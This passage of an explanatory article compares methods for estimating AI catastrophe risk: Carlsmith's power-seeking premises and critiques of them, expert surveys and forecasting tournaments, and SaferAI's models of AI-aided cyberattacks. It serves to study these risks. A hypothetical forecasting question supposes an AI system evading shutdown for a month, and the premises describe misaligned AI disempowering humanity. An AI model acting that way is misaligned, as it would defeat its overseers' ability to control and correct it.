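| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist assigns each way of surviving nine times the probability of working that the pessimist does. The pessimist's estimate of the probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's.

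Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the strong optimist is too confident, given the difficulties. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus a combined 50% chance of saving humanity. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, they must be more than 90% sure that alignment or oversight will work if the plateaus fail. That is a high level of confidence, but the argument doesn't show that it is mistaken.

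The four ways of surviving also affect one another. In one scenario, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Without that disaster, nobody bans further research, and a later system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. Better oversight has therefore made a cultural plateau less likely. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that, because the layers are structurally related, someone with no view either way should give doom a higher probability than they might at first. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is correct only if each 50% is the chance of failure given that the earlier ways have failed. If someone has instead judged each way separately and given each a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail could be anything from 0% to 50%.

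### Requirements for doom and requirements for survival

The result depends on which outcome requires several things to happen together. Framing the argument around survival instead of doom does not change it by itself. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his six premises as six ways of avoiding catastrophe and gets a 95% chance of safety, which is equivalent to his original 5% chance of catastrophe.

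Multiplying premises can give very different estimates depending on whether the argument lists requirements for catastrophe or for survival, even if the person making the estimate knows equally little in both cases. Suppose someone has no idea whether any of the premises is true and gives each a probability of 50%. If catastrophe requires three things, this person's probability of catastrophe is 12.5%. If survival requires three things, the probability of survival is 12.5%, so the probability of catastrophe is 87.5%.

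Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives a more realistic version. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem of alignment is fairly easy (75%) and the research culture is competent and takes alignment seriously (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival. The numbers aren't Soares's own estimates. He used them to show that multiplying modest-looking numbers can give a pessimistic result when survival depends on several conditions all being met.

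Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, for instance if the problem proves easy enough to solve in less than 20 years. He accepts that his own list of requirements for catastrophe has the same weakness. He calls his total a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises.

Omissions have the opposite effect in *AI Survival Stories*, where leaving out a way of surviving makes destruction look more likely than it is. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention some odd cases, such as several hostile AIs that keep one another in check, and suggest that a fuller model could include "other survival stories". If these had a 20% chance of saving humanity after everything else had failed, the pessimist's estimate of 65.6% would fall to 52.5%.

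### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four. On Silver's numbers, his chance of passing the other two was at most 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%. The Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy* says the original 2% may have been reasonable. Silver's mistake was probably to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would be no stronger than he had looked at the start.

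Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. In a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky argues that people don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened, and that they overlook other routes to the same outcome. He adds that people tend to give each stage a middling probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. He considers the method doomed and recommends that nobody use it.

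Yudkowsky had cited one of Kaufman's posts as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. The post multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for cryonics, the freezing of a body for later revival, to succeed. Kaufman replies that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating a frozen person's brain would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps having succeeded, and that the many "other" categories in his first attempt added up to a 75% chance of failure.

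He also points out that businesses routinely estimate the share of people who will take each step towards becoming customers and multiply the results, which works better than guessing the total. This is good evidence for the method when businesses can count customers, but much weaker evidence for applying it to a chain of premises about AI, because nobody has observed a world in which Carlsmith's premise 3 is true.

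Soares suspects that Carlsmith commits the fallacy. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will give each a probability of about 50% and end up near 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the form of the argument.

The evidence on this charge is mixed. Carlsmith condensed his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product stayed at about 5% instead of rising towards 12.5%. But he had tried to keep his numbers consistent, so the agreement is not an independent check. Soares made quick guesses for both versions and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

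The objection is stronger against premise 5. Soares thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everybody. He therefore considers premise 5 very likely if premise 4 is true, and gives it 95%. This change alone would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 12.2%. Carlsmith answered that he was sympathetic and had been thinking of revising premise 5 for this reason. He had discussed the problem of linked premises in his report, but still suspected that he had underestimated the link between these two.

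The multiplication rule is still correct. Carlsmith points out that some predictions do require several unlikely things, such as winning the lottery and, shortly afterwards, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. If one underlying fact would make several premises true together, he recommends making that fact a premise. In Silver's case, it might have been "Trump is actually a really effective campaigner". Carlsmith's candidates for AI include a very fast takeoff and a generally incompetent civilisation.

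### Simulating the uncertainty

Carlsmith gives premise 3 a single probability, 40%, but other people give very different ones. Bates tried to include this spread in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, for their probabilities on questions based on Carlsmith's premises. The questions omitted Carlsmith's 2070 deadline and concerned only an AI that humans had lost control of.

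Bates then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each of 5,000 repetitions, the computer picked one person's answer to each question, choosing separately for each, and multiplied the answers. The median of the resulting risks was just under 3% and the mean was around 15%. About 5% of the results were 50% or higher.

The mean estimate is higher than the median because the probabilities are multiplied. One low probability can make the product small, and a high probability for another premise can't offset it, because no probability exceeds 100%. Suppose that each of six premises has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.3, with even odds and independently of the others. The median product is 2.0%, which results when three premises are high and three are low. The average probability for each premise is 0.6, so the mean product is 0.6⁶,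 or 4.7%. More than half of that mean comes from the 11% of cases in which at least five premises are high.

Bates's best estimate of the risk, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds rather than the mean or the median. It is calculated by multiplying the odds from all 5,000 simulated results and taking the 5,000th root, which gives very small risks a lot of influence. Some forecasters use this average to pool different people's opinions, but most of the simulated results combine answers from several respondents and so don't represent any one person's opinion.

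A decision-maker who maximises expected value needs the mean. Suppose 1,000 patients need the same operation. The risk of death is 1% for 900 of them and 60% for the other 100, and no doctor can tell which patients are which. If all of them have the operation, about 9 + 60 = 69 will die. A patient who doesn't know their group therefore faces the mean risk of 6.9%, even though the median is 1%, and should refuse the operation if the highest risk they would accept is 5%.

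Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. The mean can mislead there because it is an average number of civilisations, while the question is whether there are any. If our galaxy is equally likely to contain a billion civilisations or none, the mean is half a billion, but there is still a 50% chance that we are alone. Bates's simulated results, by contrast, are already probabilities of catastrophe, so their mean is the overall probability of catastrophe.

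The spread is still useful for deciding what to investigate. A test that identified the 100 high-risk patients would let the other 900 have the operation safely. Bates likewise recommends spending more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, and that advice holds even if 1.6% is the wrong summary.

But the simulation probably gets the spread wrong, because it draws each answer separately. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think a misaligned AI would be hard to stop, and separate draws lose this connection, as Bates acknowledges. Losing it can affect the mean as well as the median. If one underlying fact made the probabilities of all six premises in the earlier example 0.9 or all six 0.3, with equal chance, the mean would rise from 4.7% to 26.6%.

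### Finding the disagreement

Carlsmith's and Soares's totals differ by a factor of more than 13. As with Bostrom and Goertzel, the ratios show where the difference comes from.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 85% | 1.31 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 1.46 |
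| 5. Humanity is disempowered | 40% | 95% | 2.38 |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| **Total** | **5.1%** | **69%** | **13.4** |

Premises 3 and 5 account for a factor of 5.3 in the gap between Carlsmith's total and Soares's, and the other four premises together account for a factor of 2.5. If Carlsmith used Soares's numbers for premises 3 and 5 and kept his own for the rest, his total would be 27%. Bates found a similar pattern in the survey. The experts put humanity's chance of containing an AI that tried to take over at about one in four, while the other respondents put it at about one in two. This difference explained nearly all of the gap between the two groups' totals.

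Evidence can bear on a disagreement this specific. Part of the dispute over premise 5 is whether a disaster short of catastrophe would make governments act. Soares cites the coronavirus pandemic, which cost about $10 trillion but which he did not expect to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith cites Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that he thinks are instructive about how civilisation reacts. Neither precedent settles the dispute, but readers can consider which one an AI disaster would resemble.

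The comparison is inexact because the two men don't mean quite the same thing by each premise. Soares says he used his own, broader idea of a dangerous AI system, so some of the difference may come from definitions. The list of premises also excludes people using AI to seize power, and misaligned systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power, so even perfect agreement on the six numbers would give no information about how likely those catastrophes are.

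Bates searched two online forums for models of AI catastrophe with explicit probabilities and found eleven. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews of it that put new numbers into essentially the same six premises, so the popularity of these premises does not show that they are the right ones.

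## Probabilities from expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

The probabilities in the fault trees and chains of premises came from very few people. Other researchers have surveyed hundreds or thousands. The typical estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, was well under 1% in one group and around 50% in another. Much of this difference comes from who answered, exactly what they were asked and how the researchers combined the answers.

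### How expert elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts where data are lacking. The analyst first words each question so that somebody can later check the answer. For example, the analyst might ask whether an AI system will have killed more than a million people by 2031, since people could probably agree on the answer by then, instead of asking whether AI will "turn out dangerous", which is too vague to settle.

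The experts then need some training, because most people give ranges that are too narrow. They can discover this from practice questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Suppose an expert gives ten ranges and is 90% sure of each. About nine should contain the true value. If only five do, she is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would capture five or fewer only about once in 600 such tests.

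For the real questions, the experts each write down a low, a middle and a high value, with their reasons. They do this alone so that nobody copies a senior colleague. They then discuss their reasons and estimate again.

The analyst also scores the experts on questions with known answers. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and experts get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 50% and 0.30 if she reports 100%. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's version of elicitation, experts who do better on the test questions get more weight in the combined answer.

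In the Delphi method, experts exchange views anonymously. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a recent example, in which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, saw their peers' reasoning and revised their answers.

These experts had different priorities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice when they named their top three concerns, but only 26.8% chose it. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 8th among these concerns but 20th for severity. One possible reason is that experts rated severity only for the risks they specialised in, but could choose their top concerns from the full list. The ranking can therefore depend on which experts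 answer, even within a single study.

An opinion survey leaves out most of these steps. People receive an email and answer once, without practice, discussion or scoring. A survey can reach thousands of researchers, so it is a good way to learn what a profession thinks, but collecting more estimates doesn't test their accuracy. Analysts have begun to use fuller elicitation for narrower questions about cyber and biological attacks, sometimes with language models as the forecasters.

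### Combining two forecasts

Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe a probability of 1% and another gives it 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. The geometric mean, the square root of 0.01 × 0.5, is 7.1%.

The geometric means of forecasters' probabilities for catastrophe and for survival can add up to less than 100%. The same two people, who put catastrophe at 1% and 50%, would put survival at 99% and 50%. The geometric means are 7.1% for catastrophe and 70.4% for survival, which total about 77%. Forecasters avoid this problem by taking the geometric mean of the odds, p / (1 − p), instead. The odds of catastrophe here are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean converts back to a probability of 9.1%.

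| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 50% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% and 50% | 25.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% and 90% | 45.5% | 23.2% |

Lowering the cautious forecast from 1% to 0.01% barely changes the arithmetic mean but cuts the geometric mean by a factor of nine. This sensitivity is a worry because few people can say whether an unprecedented event is a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-ten-thousand risk. Geometric pooling makes sense if both forecasters have the same evidence and each one's error multiplies the odds by a random factor, because such errors tend to cancel out. The arithmetic mean is right if one of the two forecasters is correct and each is equally likely to be the correct one, as with the patients who could not tell whether they belonged to the high-risk group.

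Either average can hide the reason for the disagreement. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suspects that some of the optimists expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Suppose the 1% forecaster thinks a ban is 98% likely and would remove the risk entirely, but puts the chance of catastrophe without one at 50%. The other forecaster expects no ban. The two then disagree only about whether a ban will happen. A government that took 25.5%, or even 1%, as the risk of letting development continue would be badly misreading the forecasts, since both forecasters put that risk at 50%. Survey designers can avoid this problem by asking for the probability of catastrophe with a ban and without one.

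### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament that came much closer to proper elicitation than a survey does. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that it recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change between June and October. They deliberated in four stages, and FRI rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

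Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that experts and superforecasters in a forecasting tournament converged very little on the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100, despite debating it. The median expert gave it a probability of 3%, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, explains the hope that experts' knowledge of the subjects and superforecasters' forecasting skill would lead them to a shared answer when they competed in teams for cash prizes.

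Months of argument probably had so little effect partly because the forecasters lacked feedback. A superforecaster usually finds out within a year or two whether she was wrong, but nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until then, and nobody will ever score it if humanity goes extinct, so prizes for accuracy can't help much with such a question.

Each group also had a reason to discount the other's judgement. Experts could say that a good record of forecasting elections and wars does not qualify someone to judge a new technology. Superforecasters could reply that people who already worry about extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it.

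The arguments may also have been weak evidence. By Bayes' theorem, moving someone from 0.38% to 3% takes evidence that is about eight times as likely if AI will kill everyone as if it won't. A clever argument for doom is weaker evidence than that if clever people would have produced it either way. Someone who expected good arguments from both sides has little reason to change her mind on hearing them.

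### What the resolved questions can show

The tournament also included near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups did equally well.

The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI progress. Longterm Wiki reports that the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that then occurred, and the experts 24.6%. When an event happens, a forecast of 9.7% has a Brier score of 0.82 and one of 24.6% has a score of 0.57, both worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Scoring only events that happened favours people who give high probabilities to everything, but the superforecasters clearly expected slower progress than followed. They had submitted their last forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before the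 release of ChatGPT.

There is only weak evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. An extinction forecast depends both on how powerful AI becomes and on what powerful AI would do, and questions about AI progress test only the first.

Suppose a superforecaster put the extinction risk at 0.38% by giving extremely powerful AI a 10% chance of appearing by 2100, and extinction a 3.8% chance if it does. If she raises the 10% to 25% because of her poor record, her estimate rises to 0.95%. Even if she becomes certain that the technology is coming, it rises only to 3.8%. If she had started from a 50% chance of powerful AI and a 0.76% chance of extinction given that AI, the same certainty would only double her estimate. The effect of the tournament's results therefore depends on how each superforecaster reached her estimate, which can't be worked out from the estimate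 alone.

Scoring the extinction forecasts directly would require far more cases than history can provide. If 100 independent events each had a 3% chance of happening, there would be about a 5% chance that none happened. If each had a 0.38% chance, there would be about a 68% chance that none happened. A hundred such cases could therefore be enough to distinguish the two forecasts fairly well, but humanity can go extinct only once. Questions about AI progress are also not independent, since one unexpectedly fast year could decide several of them together.

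### The continuing expert panel

FRI now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and compares its answers with those of superforecasters and the public. Repeated surveys have an advantage over a single tournament because FRI can score people's forecasts and also track how their views change.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, adds that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

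The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) initially misreported the panel's answers to one question as probabilities. FRI had described slow and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms every human software engineer and develops cancer cures on its own. The experts predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario best matched reality. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), which criticised the question, quotes FRI's original statement that the average expert gave the scenario a 23% chance. A discussion under FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected its wording.

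The share of the panel expected to choose the rapid scenario is very different from the probability that most of the panel will choose it. If everyone on the panel were certain that exactly 23% of the members would choose the rapid scenario in 2030, the average answer would be 23%, but the probability that most would choose it would be zero.

In late spring 2026 the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, describes the institute's polling as the best attempt its writers know of to quantify the danger. They write that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but they find the odds worryingly high.

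### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys about extinction, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

According to Portfolio's account, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, including the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

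The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Hanania reports that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean for the same question rose by only about two points, from the 16.2% noted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group moves across the middle. With all versions of the extinction question combined, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%. If a few per cent of them had answered 5% instead, the reported median might not have changed.

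Wording has a large effect on the answers to some questions. The 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. For the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The two questions sound almost the same, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart. In the 2023 survey the gap was 69 years.

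The extinction question seems less sensitive to wording. Combining its three versions changed the 2024 mean only from 18.3% to 18.2%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, however, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked.

Reporters sometimes change the question after people have answered it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls the headlines about the 2023 survey, which announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The respondents had been thinking about extinction or disempowerment, and a person could believe that the second is much more likely than the first. The outcomes in other studies differ even more:

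| Study | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI tournament, superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| FRI tournament, experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10% (median) |
| Delphi study, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

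The Delphi experts' high percentages do not show that they were more pessimistic than the others, because they were estimating the chance of a less severe outcome. Their threshold was $100 billion in damage, a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and that premise is still two steps short of an existential catastrophe.

The low response rate is a separate problem. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the previous survey, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the invitation. The response rate was 15% then and has since fallen. If the people who didn't reply in 2024 were half as likely as the respondents to give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited would be about 28% instead of 51%. Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings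 have made people underestimate how robust the method is. But nobody can measure the opinions of the people who didn't reply, so the 51% figure describes only the respondents.

The sample probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, since Portfolio notes that these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with current and former staff of these companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The interviews are a poor substitute for a survey because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

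*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a more strongly self-selected group, people who had come to an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event began, their median answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was around 50%. The adapted version specified that AI development would continue unimpeded, which rules out a ban and could have raised the estimates by itself.

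Publishing at a major conference doesn't make someone an expert on catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. This weakens the case for deferring to the median researcher. But it doesn't show that learning those ideas makes forecasts more accurate, because people who study them may already have been more worried.

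### Looking for the source of the disagreement

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller, more intensive approach called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. The "concerned" group, all domain experts, gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, while the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%.

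The gap is far wider than in the tournament. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. It is hard to imagine a single observation that strong, except the beginnings of the catastrophe itself. Several weaker, independent observations could also be enough, such as three that are each about six times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

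Forecasters can search for such observations with a conditional tree. They start with the long-run forecast and propose questions that will resolve within a few years. For each question, they estimate the chance of a yes and what the long-run forecast would become after a yes and after a no. They can then extend the tree by adding questions under each answer.

The examples below are invented. They all start from a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

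| Question, to resolve by 2030 | Chance of yes | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI system evade shutdown for a month outside any test? | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points |
| Does AI pass a certain difficult exam? | 50% | 11% | 9% | 1 point |
| Does an AI system kill a million people? | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 1 point |

The two possible new forecasts, weighted by the chances of yes and no, must average 10%, the present forecast. Someone who expects the answer to raise her forecast on average should raise it now. The table also shows why the most dramatic question isn't always the most useful. A disaster with a million deaths would change almost anybody's mind, but it is so unlikely by 2030 that asking about it is no more useful, on average, than asking about the exam. The evasion question is much more useful because a yes is realistic and would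 change the forecast a lot.

The answer to a question may change both groups' estimates without bringing them closer together. Suppose the concerned group thinks evasion by 2030 is 50% likely, and would raise its probability of catastrophe from 20% to 30% if evasion happens by then and lower it to 10% if it doesn't. The sceptics think evasion is 5% likely, and would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 1% if it happens and lower it to about 0.07% if it doesn't. If evasion happens, the gap between the groups grows from about 20 percentage points to 29, but the ratio of their estimates falls from 167 to 30. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to about 10 points, but the ratio is still 136. Whether the two groups have come closer depends on the measure. Percentage points are usually better for decisions based on expected value, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is proportional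 to its probability.

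## Risk estimates built on measured capabilities and incidents

Risk analysts have begun to estimate how much damage today's AI systems could help people do, based on how many test tasks the systems solve. They adapt the probabilistic risk assessment that engineers developed for nuclear reactors. They study events much smaller than extinction, such as ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. These attacks happen every year, so analysts have some data to start from and can test their estimates against later data.

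Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that harm depends on an AI's measured capabilities and also on who is attacking, what they attack and how the attack unfolds. For example, an AI that writes excellent malware adds little to the damage if criminals already have plenty of malware and lack only a way into their victims' networks.

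### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a method for turning test scores into estimates of damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method's six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack, including a ransomware attack on a small company.

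Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The team's lists of each gave 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they chose attacks that were realistic, had been common and seemed likely to become easier with AI. They concede that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars.

The team calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They then split the chance of success into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use. They include a stage only if failing at it would stop the whole attack, so an AND gate joins the stages. When a stage offers several techniques, they use an OR gate if the attacker can try them all and a "CHOICE" gate if picking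 one rules out the others. If two independent techniques each work half the time, the stage succeeds 75% of the time under OR and 50% under CHOICE.

The team estimates a baseline for each quantity, which is its value in a world where attackers get no real help from AI. The estimates draw on crime data and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviews them. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team sent one expert 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the check tested only one reviewer.

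The researchers tied each quantity to a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. They used Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the Cybench puzzles by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Neither benchmark tests the ability to trick people into giving away passwords, although some of the nine attacks depend on it.

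**Experts estimate how AI changes the quantity.** They assume that attackers have full access to an AI and that a particular task is the hardest it can reliably solve. They then give a best guess for the quantity, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The ransomware model has ten quantities and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. The team invited 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part in two rounds with a discussion in between.

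**Combine the estimates.** The team turns each answer into a probability distribution and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, they use a distribution with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, whose mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the damage from an attack is most likely $400,000 but could be anything from $100,000 to $2 million, the mean is about $617,000. The most likely value underestimates the mean because the damage can exceed it by up to $1.6 million but fall short of it by at most $300,000.

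Each run takes all its values from one expert, whereas Bates mixed several people's answers in each run. The answers of an expert who is pessimistic about every stage therefore produce some runs with very high damage.

### What the numbers look like

Small changes in several quantities can add up to a large change in risk. The figures below are invented.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
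|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$20 million** | **$72 million** | **3.6** |

The expected damage more than triples, even though no factor in the estimate rises by more than 60%. A company that measured only whether its AI made attacks more likely to succeed would miss more than half of the increase.

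SaferAI had tried the method on a single step in an earlier study. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) summarises that study and repeats it with AI systems in place of the experts. The panels estimated how likely attackers are to succeed in developing a piece of malware, given a baseline of 25% without AI. Estimates from the human and AI panels ranged from about 27% to 34% if the AI could solve only the easiest of five Cybench tasks, and from 38% to 82% if it could solve the hardest. If nothing else in the attack changes, a rise from 25% to 38% makes a successful attack about 1.5 times as likely, and a rise to 82% makes it 3.3 times as likely.

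The panels agreed that better AI means more risk, but not on how much more. The estimates of the two human panels alone differed by 16.6 percentage points on average.

In the full study, Murray and colleagues found that the best AI available in October 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. An AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks would increase it significantly further. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions, and some of the experts' answers show why. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave an estimate three times lower for the same quantity with AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

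The method probably also leaves out some of the worst cases. The experts' ranges express uncertainty about the average attack, not the full variation between attacks. Suppose 99 attacks cause $100,000 of damage each and one causes $100 million. The average is about $1.1 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will answer $100,000. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. They also assume that the number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

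### Networks and bands

SaferAI's models are small Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event has a table of its probabilities given the events that influence it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using larger networks for a different question, whether the risk from an AI system has passed a level that society should not accept. These networks would include less detail about any one attack and more about defences. The paper is a research proposal, and nobody has yet settled whether one large network or several smaller ones would work better.

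An invented example shows what such a network could do. Suppose a government will not allow the release of an AI system if the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack in the following year is above 3%. Analysts think there is a 30% chance that the system can find serious flaws in widely used software, and a 60% chance that defenders will repair such flaws quickly. They estimate the chance of the attack in each case:

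| | Quick repairs | Slow repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The system can find serious flaws | 2% | 10% |
| It cannot | 0.5% | 1% |

Weighting the four cases by their probabilities gives about 2%, so the government allows the release. A test then shows that the system can find serious flaws, so only the top row applies and the chance rises to 5.2%. But if the developer first gives defenders enough help to guarantee quick repairs, the chance falls back to 2%. The government can see from the network how to make the release acceptable, which it would not see from a rule based only on the test result.

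SaferAI's method follows an attack in detail, so it is better for finding the stage at which the attack is easiest to stop, while the threshold network is better for combining evidence about attackers and defenders. But attackers and defenders respond to each other, and Jackson and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian network can't represent such feedback loops.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, avoid exact probabilities. Their assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood levels, from LL-0 to LL-8, and combine this with a level for the severity of the harm. To choose the likelihood level, they can multiply three probabilities:

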